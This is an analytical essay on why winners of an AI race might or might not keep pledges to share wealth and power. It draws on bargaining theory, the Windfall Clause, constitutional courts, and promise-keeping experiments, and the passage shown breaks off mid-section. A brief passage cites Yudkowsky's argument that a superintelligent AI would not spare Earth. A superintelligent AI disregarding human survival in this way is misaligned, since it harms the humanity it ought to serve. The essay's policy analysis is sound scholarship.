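War destroys things that both sides value, so two rational states should usually prefer a settlement that reflects their relative strength. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon gave two main reasons why they may fail to reach one. States have private information about their strength and intentions and an incentive to misrepresent it, and they may be unable to commit to a settlement. If A is restrained, it faces the information problem, because B would relax if it could see what A wanted. If A is aggressive, it has a commitment problem, and seeing what A wanted would alarm B even more.

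In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Powell showed that a large shift in power can cause war even if each side knows everything about the other. Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 100. If they fight today, each has an even chance of taking it all and loses 20 in the fighting, so each expects 30. If B waits, A will soon be strong enough to take everything. Both would do better with a peaceful settlement that gave A 60 and B 40. But if A would hand over the 40 only after becoming dominant, B can see that A will keep it instead, so B fights now for an expected 30.

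A could prevent the war by giving B at least 30 while the two are still evenly matched. If A can hand over only 10 in time, it has to promise the remaining 20, and B has no reason to believe that promise. The war then happens even though A would gladly have given B enough to avoid it, and would have been sincere in saying so.

B could also respond by racing. Patell and Guest warn that frightened governments might develop and deploy AI more recklessly to keep up with the United States. The researchers they cite disagree widely about whether any government would start a preventive war. Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors think the danger is serious, whereas Burdette and colleagues think AI probably won't cause the next big war.

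### When partial reassurance is enough

This problem is worst if B is sure that A will soon be able to dominate it. Patell and Guest reply that real governments would be much less certain. They might doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, or that it would use one to threaten their survival. American leaders would then only have to make rivals confident enough in their restraint not to attack, rather than prove it beyond doubt.

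With the figures used above, B attacks only if it thinks the chance of domination is greater than 20%. Suppose B thinks there is a 60% chance that such an advantage is possible, a 70% chance that A will get it if it is possible, and a 60% chance that A would then use it against B. The overall risk is about 25%, so B attacks. To prevent the attack, A has to lower B's estimate that it would use the advantage from 60% to about 47%. If B were certain that the advantage was possible and that A would get it, A would have to lower that estimate to 20%. Appointing cautious officials or holding regular talks might achieve the smaller reduction but probably not the larger one.

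Such measures can backfire. For instance, new rules for AI-designed weapons could suggest that the United States expects to have them soon. If A lowered the last figure to 47% but the announcement raised the middle one from 70% to 90%, the overall risk would return to about 25%. Patell and Guest think the benefits probably outweigh this danger, because new rules are only weak evidence that a decisive advantage is coming.

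B may also expect any American advantage to be temporary. In that case, it only has to think that A's leaders and their successors will probably show restraint until B catches up.

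## Promising while nobody knows who will win

While any rival in an AI race could still lose nearly everything, each has a selfish reason to promise to share if it wins, provided that the others promise the same. Once one of them knows it has won, it no longer has that reason. Similarly, a homeowner and an insurance company can make a deal that suits them both while neither knows whether the house will burn down, but no company will sell the owner a policy after a fire.

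### An insurance deal between two powers

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) works through an example with the United States and China. Each controls 10 units of resources today. If they make no deal, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage and control 10,000 units, while the other falls to 1. Both agree that the chance of an American victory is p.

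Forethought assumes that each country's utility is the base-10 logarithm of its resources, so every tenfold increase adds the same utility. One unit has a utility of 0, 100 units have a utility of 2, and 10,000 have a utility of 4. The United States therefore expects a utility of 4p from the race. Its certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount it would value as much as the race, is 10^(4p) units, and China's is 10^(4(1 − p)).

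At even odds, each country expects a utility of 2, so it would accept anything over 100 guaranteed units instead of racing. Together they need 200 units, and the winner will have 10,000 to share. The deal therefore creates a surplus of 9,800, and an even split gives each country fifty times the least it would accept. For any odds, the surplus is

**S(p) = 10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1 − p)).**

| Chance that the US wins | Least the US accepts | Least China accepts | Surplus |
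|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6.3 | 8,409 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

The favourite prefers an even split to racing until its chance of winning passes about 92.5%. At 99%, both countries would still prefer some deal to racing, but the United States, as the favourite, would demand at least 91% of everything.

The whole surplus comes from the assumption that extra resources matter less to a country that already has a lot. If every unit were equally valuable, the gamble at even odds would be worth 5,000.5 units to each country. Together they would need 10,001 at any odds, slightly more than they have to share, so there would be no surplus. With a square-root utility function, which lies between linear and logarithmic utility, the surplus at even odds is about 4,900. The case for an early deal therefore depends on how much the rivals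 dislike risk, and a winner with very large ambitions may not have logarithmic utility.

### Why waiting wastes the gain

News changes the odds as the race goes on. Suppose the two countries start with even odds, and a coming test will show that one of them has a 90% chance of winning. Neither knows which country it will be, but the surplus will fall from 9,800 to 6,016 either way.

News can also make a race more even. If the United States has an 80% chance now, the test might raise it to 99% or lower it to 61%, with equal probability. The surplus from the deal is 8,409 today. After the test it would be either 879 or 9,688, which averages 5,284. The possible loss is larger than the possible gain because the surplus falls more steeply the further the odds are from even.

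Forethought proves this in general. If two countries reason well and have the same information, their best guess of tomorrow's p is today's p, because they would already have adjusted for any change they expected. The surplus is a concave function of p, so by Jensen's inequality its expected value after any news is never higher than its value now.

The leader may still want to wait. Suppose the two countries always give each side the least it would accept and then split the surplus equally. If they sign at 80%, the United States gets 5,789 units and China gets 4,211. If they sign after the test, the United States gets either 9,560 or 5,120, a gamble it values as much as a certain 7,000. China gets about 440 or 4,880, which it values only as much as a certain 1,470.

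Forethought replies that the weaker side can offer the leader a larger share for signing early. In this example, China could offer the United States 7,500 units and keep 2,500, which would be better for both than waiting. But this offer is itself a promise, because if China won the race, it would have to hand over three-quarters of what it had won. The more generous its offer, the more it would then gain by breaking its word. Forethought appeals to the Coase theorem, but Acemoglu's objection to political uses of the theorem applies, because no court could make China keep its promise.

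### If both sides expect to win

Real rivals may not agree on the odds, and each may think it is ahead. Under logarithmic utility, they can still reach a deal even when they disagree widely. If both countries put their own chance at 90%, each demands at least 3,981 units, which leaves about 2,040 to divide. Each country would accept an even split unless it put its own chance above about 92.5%.

Less cautious rivals will make a deal only if they are less optimistic about winning. With square-root utility, both countries accept an even split only if neither puts its own chance of winning above about 70%. If they value every unit equally, even slight overconfidence on both sides rules out any deal. Leaders who feel certain of winning are also likely to be the ones who most want everything, so both obstacles may occur together.

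### Choosing without knowing one's place

Philosophers have long used this kind of ignorance to work out what is fair. The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that if people maximised their expected utility without knowing which position in society they would occupy, they would choose the arrangement with the greatest total welfare. John Rawls later used a similar device, the veil of ignorance, but argued that people behind it would make the worst position as good as possible.

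The two approaches can recommend different deals. One plan might give both countries 3,000 units, while another gives the winner 9,000 and the loser 2,000. With logarithmic utility and even odds, Harsanyi's negotiators prefer the unequal plan, which has an average utility of 3.63 compared with 3.48. Rawls's negotiators prefer the equal one. Both groups would reject a race that left the loser with 1 unit.

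Forethought suggests that early deals resemble choices behind such a veil, though only a partial one. Suppose the United States and China must agree on how much the winner keeps, whichever country wins. At even odds, both would choose 5,000 units. If the United States has an 80% chance of winning, it would want the winner to keep 8,000 and China would want the winner to keep 2,000, because each prefers the rule that suits the position it expects to be in.

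Uncertainty about who will win also protects only those who might win. A country with no chance of building transformative AI can't offer a share of its own possible victory in exchange, so the two powers would not need to include it in their agreement. Such a country might be better off with two dominant powers than with one, because it could play them off against each other, but it would depend on their generosity for a share.

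People who bargain this early may not understand what they are giving up. Forethought cites Russia in the 1990s, when the government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and quickly sold their vouchers for very little, and a small number of insiders became extremely rich. To limit such mistakes, Forethought suggests that society could stop individuals from staking more than, say, 10% of their eventual claim on future resources.

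A similar limit on the two powers would preserve much of the insurance. If the winner keeps 9,000 units and gives the loser 1,000, entering the race at even odds is as good as having a certain 3,000. Entering is worth 100 without a deal and 5,000 with an even split. A pledge of a tenth therefore provides more than half of the benefit of an even split, and the winner has much less to gain by breaking it.

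### The Windfall Clause

The best-developed proposal for companies is the Windfall Clause, a binding contract under which AI firms would donate part of their profits if those profits ever became enormous (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020, *The Windfall Clause*). O'Keefe said in the Future of Life Institute's *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* that the name comes from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

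The report counts annual profits as a windfall if they exceed a substantial fraction of the world's economic output, such as 1%. Its illustrative schedule works like income tax, with a higher rate on each further slice of profit:

| Slice of profit, as a share of world output | Share of that slice the firm donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

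For example, a firm might make a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when the report projects world output of $268 trillion. It would owe nothing on the first $268 billion, about $24 billion on the next slice and $464 billion on the rest, for a total of $488 billion, or just under a tenth of its profit. The small payments on the second slice would get firms used to paying before they owed large sums, and would make it harder for a firm to argue later that it had never meant the contract to be binding.

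A firm can afford to promise this much because it probably won't have to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues imagined a firm in 2019 with a 1% chance of earning enough profit to owe $488 billion a year from 2060 onwards. Discounted at 10% a year, the obligation would cost about $65 billion if it were certain, so its expected cost is about $650 million. For comparison, the largest corporate donor of 2015 gave away $447 million in that year alone.

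But the expected cost rises quickly once a firm expects to win. If the same firm had a 50% chance of reaching those profits within five years, the contract would cost it about $1.4 trillion in expectation, more than 2,000 times as much. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore call their project time-sensitive. The higher expected cost would also create a legal problem. They argue that American company law permits directors to sign partly because the expected cost is low.

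In return for signing, the firm could get public goodwill, engineers who want to work for a responsible employer, and some protection from hostile governments. A mining company in the Belgian Congo sought such protection in 1946. It had made huge profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb and, fearing criticism and nationalisation, offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare. The governor declined to avoid drawing attention to how much the company had earned.

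By the time the firm owes $488 billion, it has already had most of these benefits. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that the firm could then bribe or threaten judges, or use its technology to defeat any lawsuit. They suggest giving the recipients part-ownership of the firm and access to any AI that would help it in court. The clause could support a pledge to share wealth, but not one to leave the large questions to shared deliberation, because the firm would keep control of the technology.

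Directors who serve their shareholders should be less willing to sign as a windfall becomes more likely, so O'Keefe and colleagues treat a signature as evidence that the firm does not expect a windfall soon. A similar suspicion could spoil a deal between rivals, because if one offers to share equally, the other may conclude that the first is secretly behind and so hold out for more.

### Signing before or after a leader emerges

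In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) studied whether firms that had signed a windfall clause would want to leave once they knew who was ahead. They used an earlier model of an AI race in which each firm can go faster by taking less care. Each firm chooses a safety level from 0 to 1, and the firm with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. Winning without a disaster is worth 1, and a disaster leaves everyone with nothing.

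The leader's safety level depends on its lead, Δ, and on how much firms dislike losing, e. In the paper's standard example, e is 0.5, so a rival's safe victory is worth half as much to a firm as its own. If firms know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. A lead of 0.2 therefore gives a safety level of 0.4 and a 60% chance of disaster.

Now suppose the winner has pledged to donate a share τ of its prize, and that each unit it donates feels to every firm like a loss of d. If d is 0.4, a donated dollar is worth 60 cents to them. The leader's safety level becomes

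**s = (Δ/e) × (1 − τd)/(1 − τ),**

again up to a maximum of 1. A larger pledge makes the leader more careful, because firms have less reason to take risks for a prize they will mostly give away. If they pledge everything, nobody cares who wins and the winner is completely safe.

Firms that sign early don't know who will be ahead. In the standard example, with two firms and no clause, the average risk of disaster is about 23% and each firm's expected payoff is about 0.58. If both pledge the entire prize, the risk disappears and each gets 1 − d, the value it places on a donated dollar. Both therefore gain from giving everything away if that value is more than about 58 cents. This gain comes from a safer race, so unlike Forethought's insurance, it doesn't require firms to dislike risk.

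Once the leader is known, its view of the clause depends on the size of its lead. The table shows its payoffs when e is 0.5 and d is 0.4:

| Leader's lead | Payoff without a clause | Payoff if it pledges everything | Smallest pledge that makes it fully safe | Payoff with that smaller pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 87% | 0.65 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 71% | 0.71 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 29% | 0.88 |
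| 0.5 or more | 1.00 | 0.60 | None needed | 1.00 |

A leader that is only slightly ahead would rather keep the full pledge than have no clause, because without one it would have to take dangerous risks to win. But it would most like to reduce the pledge to the smallest one that still makes it fully safe. A leader with a lead of 0.5 or more can already be completely safe without a clause, so any clause makes it worse off.

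Bova and colleagues conclude that firms would rarely want to withdraw after learning one another's capabilities, and they call an early clause a credible commitment. This conclusion fits races with many firms better than their two-firm example. They assume each firm's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2, so with two firms, the leader is ahead by at least 0.5 in 56% of races. If d is 0.4, the leader would prefer no clause to the full pledge in about 72% of races. With ten firms, leads are usually much narrower, and these figures fall to about 6% and 20%.

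The finding also concerns only what firms learn while they are still racing. At that stage the leader may want to keep the clause because it calms its rivals. After a safe victory there are no rivals left to calm, and the winner gets 1 by keeping the whole prize or 0.6 by honouring a full pledge. Bova and colleagues say the largest concern is whether firms will honour their commitments. They reply that firms have a lot to gain from a working clause, and so have a strong incentive to find a way to bind themselves. But if they can't find one, each firm will expect the winner to keep everything, and will cut corners on safety as if nobody had signed.

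### Courts as insurance for politicians

Politicians who write a constitution face a similar choice. A strong constitutional court will protect them if they lose the next election and obstruct them if they win. Ginsburg (2002) argued in *Economic Analysis and the Design of Constitutional Courts* that they create such courts as insurance. They should want one if their chance of losing, multiplied by the harm losing would do them, is greater than the trouble the court would cause them. Because no party knows who will govern, each prefers a court that will preserve the bargain, even if that party would try to escape the bargain after winning.

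France illustrates this. Charles de Gaulle was confident of his popularity when he shaped the constitution of the Fifth Republic, and ordinary citizens could not bring cases before the constitutional council. In 1974 President Giscard d'Estaing, whose party was small and likely to lose power, let minority groups in parliament bring cases.

Ginsburg also compared constitutional courts in 18 post-communist countries, using the gap in seats between the two largest parties to measure how dominant the leading party was. Where one party dominated, courts tended to be smaller, judges served shorter terms and citizens had less access to the courts. Only the results for court size and for an index combining all three features were statistically significant. The sample is small, and most of the elections took place after the drafters had finished, so the results may not reflect what the drafters expected.

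Ginsburg found that dominant parties create weaker courts. This is evidence against a rival theory, which holds that politicians create independent courts to make their own promises believable. If that were the main reason, dominant parties should create the strongest courts, because smaller parties have the most to fear from dominant ones. An AI race could follow the pattern Ginsburg found, with the developer that others most need to restrain being the least willing to accept restraint.

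How bad it would be to lose also matters. Epperly and Zeng's model in *Supplemental information for "The Demand for Insurance"* includes both the likelihood and the severity of the loss. Politicians who might go to prison after losing office have more reason to want fair judges than those who would only see their policies reversed. In Forethought's example, if the loser kept 100 units instead of 1, the surplus at 90% odds would fall from 6,016 to about 3,530. A leader who is likely to win may therefore still want a deal if defeat would be ruinous.

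*The "Case" for Independent Courts* (Davis 2024) extends the theory to dictators, arguing that they are more willing to accept independent courts when they see a greater risk of losing office. But uncertainty can also have the opposite effect. *Judges and Politicians* argues that in countries that are neither established democracies nor established autocracies, political competition makes courts less independent, because weak governments need obedient judges more than strong ones do. A developer with a narrow lead might likewise be especially eager to control whoever was supposed to enforce the deal.

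### When the winner no longer needs insurance

A court can protect the losers only while the government leaves it alone. *When the Devil Turns …* (Stephenson, 2003) uses a formal model to show that politicians refrain from attacking an independent court only if they face enough competition, dislike risk and care about the future, and the court's rulings are moderate. Under these conditions, a governing party tolerates the court because it may need the court's protection after losing a later election.

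Hungary shows what can happen when that prospect fades. In 2002, Ginsburg wrote that Hungary had a powerful court that was open to the public because the communists had lost credibility and the new parties were fragmented. Epperly (2019) argues that when political competition disappears in a democracy, governments attack the legal rules that protect judges. The main case is Hungary after its "constitutional coup" of 2010. Versteeg (2026), in *Judicial Independence and Court Curbing*, describes how political actors there changed the court's membership and powers after it repeatedly constrained the government. In Poland, the government began to bring the constitutional court under its control in 2015 and also refused to publish some of the court's decisions. Both courts had been part of their countries' constitutions for years, but that did not stop governments that wanted to control them.

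An AI race may offer less protection than elections do. A party that wins an election usually faces another within a few years and is again unsure of winning, but an AI race winner with a decisive strategic advantage might never face another contest. Forethought accepts that such a winner would have a strong selfish reason to break the deal, but is still "more hopeful than not" about enforcement, partly because countries might use AI systems to bind themselves.

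The winner's uncertainty before the race does not make the promise more attractive to keep afterwards. In Forethought's example, the winner now has 10,000 units for certain and has promised to give away 5,000, a deal it would refuse if someone offered it today. Gauthier's test would not oblige the winner to keep the promise either if it would have won without the deal, because it would have been better off never signing. The winner could still keep the promise as a matter of conscience, if it thinks it fair to honour a bargain that would have benefited it had it lost.

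An insurance company in the same position pays for the house that burned down because a court can make it pay and because it wants to sell more policies. The winner of an AI race would have a similar commercial reason to share what it won only if it expected to need insurance again, which could happen if rivals could challenge it in the next generation of AI. Two powers that expected a series of races might keep sharing after each one, since the winner of one could lose the next. But they would have to make sure that no single victory was large enough to end the series.

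## Whether abundance makes sharing cheap

A winner that never needs anyone again might still keep its promise if doing so costs almost nothing. Many people who are hopeful about AI expect this, reasoning that if AI makes the world thousands of times richer, the winner can give away half of everything and barely notice.

The engineer Eric Drexler argues in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024) that rivals have more reason to share when resources are about to grow. When two rivals divide a fixed stock of resources, one can gain only what the other loses. If the stock is about to grow a thousandfold, both can become vastly richer, and a fight over who gets more could destroy those gains. The table shows the gain in utility for a country that starts with half of everything, using the base-10 logarithm from the US–China example in the previous section.

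| Growth in total resources | Gain if it ends up with half | Gain if it ends up with 90% | Part of the larger gain it gets by settling for half |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.255 | 0% |
| 50% | 0.176 | 0.431 | 41% |
| Thousandfold | 3.000 | 3.255 | 92% |

The winner in Forethought's example becomes a thousand times richer, going from 10 units to 10,000, and its utility rises from 1 to 4. If it gives away half its wealth, its utility falls to about 3.70, so it loses only a tenth of the utility it gained by winning. A winner who valued every unit equally would lose about half of its gain.

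### Before and after the windfall

The difference between half and 90% is 0.255 in every row of the table. Growth makes that difference smaller relative to the total gain but doesn't reduce it. Drexler concedes in a note that a logarithm values every doubling equally, but replies that most people would care far more about going from $100,000 to $200,000 than about whether a windfall came to $100 million or $200 million. Drexler concludes that the value of an outcome depends on people's situation when they compare it with other outcomes, and that the argument holds only if they make a single decision before the expansion.

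Drexler's argument fits two countries signing a treaty before the race is over. But the winner decides whether to honour the treaty after the race, when it already has 10,000 units and would have to give up 5,000. Someone who has grown used to $200 million may strongly resent losing half of it. The argument is therefore a better reason to expect rivals to make a generous pledge than to expect the winner to keep it.

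### Small gifts and small penalties

Abundance does make it cheaper to give away a fixed amount:

| Winner's resources | Utility lost by giving away 5 units | Utility lost by giving away half |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.301 | 0.301 |
| 100 | 0.022 | 0.301 |
| 1,000 | 0.0022 | 0.301 |
| 10,000 | 0.0002 | 0.301 |

A promise to end poverty is close to a promise of a fixed amount. Rudolf Laine, whose essay *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* is mostly pessimistic, accepts that very little generosity might be enough. If American billionaires spent 1% of their wealth on foreigners, their wealth would have to double 16 times before that 1% could give everyone on Earth the equivalent of $500,000. This would take more than three centuries at 3.5% growth a year, but eight years if the economy doubled every six months.

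However, the middle column also shows what the winner would lose if others stopped trade worth 5 units to it. That boycott would hurt a country with 10 units as much as losing half its wealth, but the winner's loss would be only about 0.0002. Abundance therefore makes breaking a small promise as cheap as keeping it.

For a fixed sum, these two effects roughly cancel out. If the 10,000 units are what the winner can spend each period, trade worth 5 supports a pledge of up to about 4.5, as calculated earlier, and the limit is about the same for a winner with 100 units. A pledge to share a fixed fraction is much harder to sustain, because giving away half still lowers the winner's utility by 0.30, nearly 1,400 times as much as losing the trade would. The threat of a boycott could not make the winner give up even 0.05% of its resources.

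When so little is at stake, a weak motive can decide whether a winner keeps its promise. A winner whose wish to keep its word is worth 0.001 on this scale would have given up only about 0.02 of a unit to do so when it had 10 units. With 10,000, it would give up 23, more than twice everything it owned before the race. A mild dislike of the people it had promised to help could just as easily lead it to break the promise.

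A winner with no such motive would give nothing, however small the sum. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this point about superintelligent AI in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), against people who expect such an AI to leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. An AI that had enclosed the Sun to collect its energy would lose less than a billionth of that energy by letting Earth's sunlight through. This is about the same proportion as $77 out of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune. Arnault could give away $77 if he wanted to, but Yudkowsky argues that being able to give it doesn't mean he would want to.

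Human winners will seldom be as indifferent as the AI Yudkowsky has in mind. But even a generous winner can't support every good cause, and it might look after its compatriots without ever considering anyone else. A pledge can give a winner's vague wish to do good a specific direction by naming the recipients in advance.

Yudkowsky also argues that trade doesn't necessarily protect the weak. The theory of comparative advantage shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but not that the stronger country gains more by buying the weaker one's labor than by taking its land. European settlers in America often preferred to take the land, and cars replaced horses even though horses could still pull carts.

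### Wants that run out and wants that don't

How willing a winner is to share its resources depends on what it wants them for. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) sets out a hopeful argument that as people get richer, even a weak wish to do good should come to determine most of their spending. This is because they soon have enough food, houses and holidays, but can go on helping others almost without limit.

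For example, a founder might get less from each extra unit she spends on comfort, but the same amount from each unit she spends on a larger project. If she gets more from comfort than from the project for the first 100 units, she spends everything on comfort when she has 10. When she has 10,000, she spends 100 on comfort and 9,900 on the project. If the project is to help other people, she will want to share no matter what she promised.

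Forethought agrees that most of a vast fortune would go to the desires that are slowest to be satisfied, but points out that these need not be altruistic. The founder might want to live as long as possible, make thousands of blissful copies of herself, collect galaxies, or cover them with shrines to herself. She could also be devoted to an ideology that others find worthless.

Billionaires satisfied their material needs long ago, and their behaviour gives little support to the hope that abundance leads to sharing. Forethought estimates that they own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away around $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. This is only weak evidence about their final intentions, since some have signed the Giving Pledge to donate most of their wealth eventually.

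A desire for status is harder to satisfy than a desire for comfort because status depends on what others have. A winner who wanted to own ten times as much as everyone else combined could give away at most a little over 9% of its wealth, however rich it became. Drexler hopes that growth will ease this problem, since everyone could live very well while the winner stayed far ahead. That would allow the winner to keep a promise to end poverty, but not a promise of equal shares.

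A winner can safely let others grow rich if defence is easier than attack, because it then needs only a limited amount of defence. If attack is easier, the winner may feel safe only while everyone else is weak. Drexler believes that countries with very unequal resources could all be secure, but leaves the argument for another occasion.

It is also hard to tell beforehand which kind of winner someone would be. While the founder has 10 units, she spends them all on comfort, and nobody can see what she would do with another 9,900. Yudkowsky warns against trusting a friend who seems to have no wish to rule the universe, because nobody has ever offered it to him. If the founder breaks her promise after winning, her values need not have changed, since she may only now be rich enough to act on some of them.

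This affects when to bargain with her. Forethought observes that people with such preferences might accept a deal today that gave them plenty of the things they will soon have enough of. Once they are very rich, more comfort will be worth nothing to them, and the others would have to offer something that advances the project.

### The winner with a mission

A founder who wanted only comfort could give away 9,900 of her 10,000 units and still be just as comfortable. A founder who wanted to fill the galaxies with happy people would see each unit as a number of lives, so she would expect giving away half to leave the future with about half as much good. This more morally ambitious founder would find sharing far more painful, and she could sincerely describe breaking her promise as a duty.

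Giving away half of the resources would be a smaller loss to the winner if the recipients wanted the same future she does, because they would spend their half on it too. She might also value letting other people decide. She would lose a lot by sharing if her goal had no limit and she believed others would waste the resources.

People with different moral views can sometimes share resources easily. In one of Forethought's examples, most people want a pleasant, familiar kind of utopia, while a minority wants as much total happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other reachable galaxy, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Compromise is harder between people who care about the same things but disagree about what to do with them. In another Forethought example, Annie and Bob both think worship is supremely important but worship different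 gods. Each would find it easier to make a deal with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment. Leading AI developers who all talk about the long-term future of humanity may likewise find compromise harder than their shared concern suggests.

A winner may also give less because there is no one else to give alongside it. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes a million people who each own a galaxy. Each cares a thousand times more about filling their own galaxy with simulations of themselves than about filling a galaxy with flourishing civilisations, which everyone values a little wherever they are. Someone who gives up their simulations alone loses 1,000 units of value and gains 1, but if everyone does it, each person loses 1,000 and gains a million. They would all vote for a tax to fund the civilisations, though each would rather the others paid.

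A single winner with the same values would have nobody to match its contribution, so it would spend everything on itself. With these preferences, at least a thousand people would have to contribute before any of them gained. The example supports spreading power widely while keeping a government that can tax, but it depends on people valuing both goods without limit. Forethought notes that people today behave more as if they gave a fixed fraction of what they have, whatever it buys. A winner who gave 6% would give away 600 of its 10,000 units, which would be a fortune to the recipients but much less than the half it had promised.

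### Money without the final say

*Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* (2026) describes how Europe could grow richer through AI and still lose control of its own affairs. Europeans might have better and cheaper goods than today but be unable to resist American demands for land, resources or military bases. Leicht doubts that such countries would still be sovereign in any relevant sense.

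Unlike a pledge to share wealth, a pledge to share deliberation would mainly require the winner to give up power. Assemblies, advisers and a few years of delay would use up very little of its wealth, but it would lose the final say, and the people it consulted might become strong enough to challenge it.

In Forethought's figures, the loser of the race has 1 unit and a utility of 0. If sharing control gave others a 7.5% chance of one day overthrowing the winner and leaving it with 1 unit, the winner's expected utility would fall from 4 to 3.70, the same loss as giving away half its wealth. A winner that valued every unit equally would prefer to give away half its wealth only if the risk of overthrow were above about 50%. So the cautious winner, who can share money most easily, is also the most reluctant to share power. Drexler also admits that the value people place on power over others "remains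 problematic" for the hopeful argument.

Money and power may be hard to separate in practice. Laine argues that today even very rich people struggle to turn money into results, because talented workers are rare and many care about things besides pay. Once AI can do the work, anyone who can afford the computers can run as many copies of the best system as they like. A winner who gave away data centres would be equipping possible rivals. Paying people an allowance would be safer for the winner, because it would let them live well but give them no way to force the winner to keep paying.

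According to Morin (2026), OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in April 2026 that could pay its returns directly to citizens. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would take half the stock of the most important AI companies as a one-time tax and place it in such a fund. If the shares carried votes, the fund would have a large say in how the companies behaved, but a citizen who received only the dividends would have no say.

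A winner might find it easier to give others control of particular places than to share control of the future as a whole. The blogger Scott Alexander points out in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* that the galaxy has about 400 billion stars and the world only about 3,000 billionaires. Other people would have room to run their own worlds, and rulers might even have to offer good conditions to attract settlers. Rulers would compete for settlers only if there were several rulers and people could leave. A single winner could still let distant worlds govern themselves with little material loss, as long as it didn't see them as a threat. That would keep a promise not to dominate others, but not a promise to let everyone help decide what happens to the rest of the galaxy.

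### Who would redistribute when strikes are pointless?

Laine's pessimism rests on an explanation of why states treat their citizens well. In Laine's account, they do so partly because liberal ideas spread and countries became rich enough to help the poor, and partly because they depend on people's work, as described earlier. AI could end that dependence. Laine thinks rulers would then treat most people more as irrelevant than as a resource to exploit. Competition between states used to reward them for educating their citizens, but it could push them to spend on AI instead. *Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays to which Laine contributed, also draws the comparison with resource-rich states.

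*The benevolence of the butcher* criticises a proposal by Sam Altman to tax capital and pay everyone a basic income. Adam Smith observed that the butcher provides our dinner out of self-interest, but the essay argues that Altman's scheme would leave people depending on companies' kindness. Some companies might be kind, as some are now, but they would be exceptions. Workers couldn't threaten to strike because nobody would want their labour.

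Alexander replies that voters may not need to strike. If several AI companies balance one another, or the government controls powerful AI of its own, nobody may be able to overthrow the state, and the usual democratic rules would still apply. Voters who reject wealth taxes today, when they think growth depends on capitalists, might change their minds once the rich are immortal and no longer work. If taxes made fortunes grow more slowly than the economy, wealth would eventually even out. Alexander considers this outcome "pretty likely".

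Even without such taxes, Alexander expects the poor to be comfortable. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (2026), he tells anxious people in Silicon Valley that they will be fine even if a few oligarchs capture everything. Dario Amodei has pledged to give 10% of his wealth to the less fortunate, so Alexander jokes that at worst they will own a moon in one of Amodei's galaxies. A tenth of a galactic fortune would indeed be plenty, but this reassurance depends on Amodei, or someone equally generous, being among the winners and keeping the pledge. *On owning galaxies* questions the more basic assumption that property rights will survive so large an upheaval. If they don't, a promised share of a company could be worthless even if nobody broke the promise.

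Experience with oil fits parts of both accounts. The Gulf monarchies share some of their oil wealth even though they don't need their subjects' taxes. Norway shares its oil wealth too, but its citizens can vote out the government that manages it. They had that power before the oil was found, so a government that tried to keep the money would have had to defeat them first. The comparison with AI is imperfect because Norway and the Gulf states still need people to work and serve in their armies.

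Laine also considers democracy people's best advantage, but notes that only about 13% of the world's population lives in a liberal democracy. The rest would depend on their own rulers or on foreign voters, who have rarely shared much with people abroad. Laine therefore wants people to lock in the benevolence of states while they still have leverage. For a pledge to share wealth, that would mean securing votes, shares or vetoes as well as money, because people who rely only on the winner's goodwill can lose their income whenever the winner changes its mind.

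## Experiments on promises and on power

Experimenters have measured how many people keep promises that nobody can enforce, and how people treat others after suddenly gaining power over them. Most participants were students dividing small sums, so their average behaviour is a poor guide to what the winner of an AI race would do. The changes to a game that made people keep their word more or less often are more informative.

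### Why people kept their word

In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) used a game in which player A decides whether to trust player B, much as a rival decides whether to hold back. If A declines, both get a small fixed sum. If A trusts B, B can either keep $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that gives A $12 five times out of six. In some sessions B could first send A a message, and many Bs promised to roll. A had no way to punish a broken promise, yet Bs rolled more often in these sessions than in sessions without messages.

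Charness and Dufwenberg thought that Bs kept their promises to avoid feeling guilty about disappointing A. Bs who believed that A expected them to roll were more likely to do so. But people may also dislike breaking their word even when it disappoints no one. A winner that only wanted to avoid disappointing people could lower their expectations first and then break its pledge without guilt. Lowering expectations would not remove the guilt if the winner also cared about keeping its word.

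Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated these motives in an experiment with 192 students in Jena. The students exchanged messages in pairs, and 79% of the time they promised to roll if they got the chance. A computer then randomly picked one student from each pair to make B's choice, with the same amounts in euros. Their position was similar to that of rivals who make a deal before they know which of them will win.

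Before the choice, the computer gave half of the deciders a new partner. These deciders knew about the swap and could read what someone else had promised the new partner. The new partners didn't know, so they expected as much as before. Among deciders who had promised to roll, 73% rolled when they kept their original partner, but only 54% rolled when they had a new partner whom someone else had promised a roll. The gap appeared in all six sessions. If deciders rolled only to avoid disappointing people, the two rates should have been about the same.

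Researchers in Rome tried the same swap in 2019 with 226 students and got a different result. They used Charness and Dufwenberg's original game, in which only B can make a promise.

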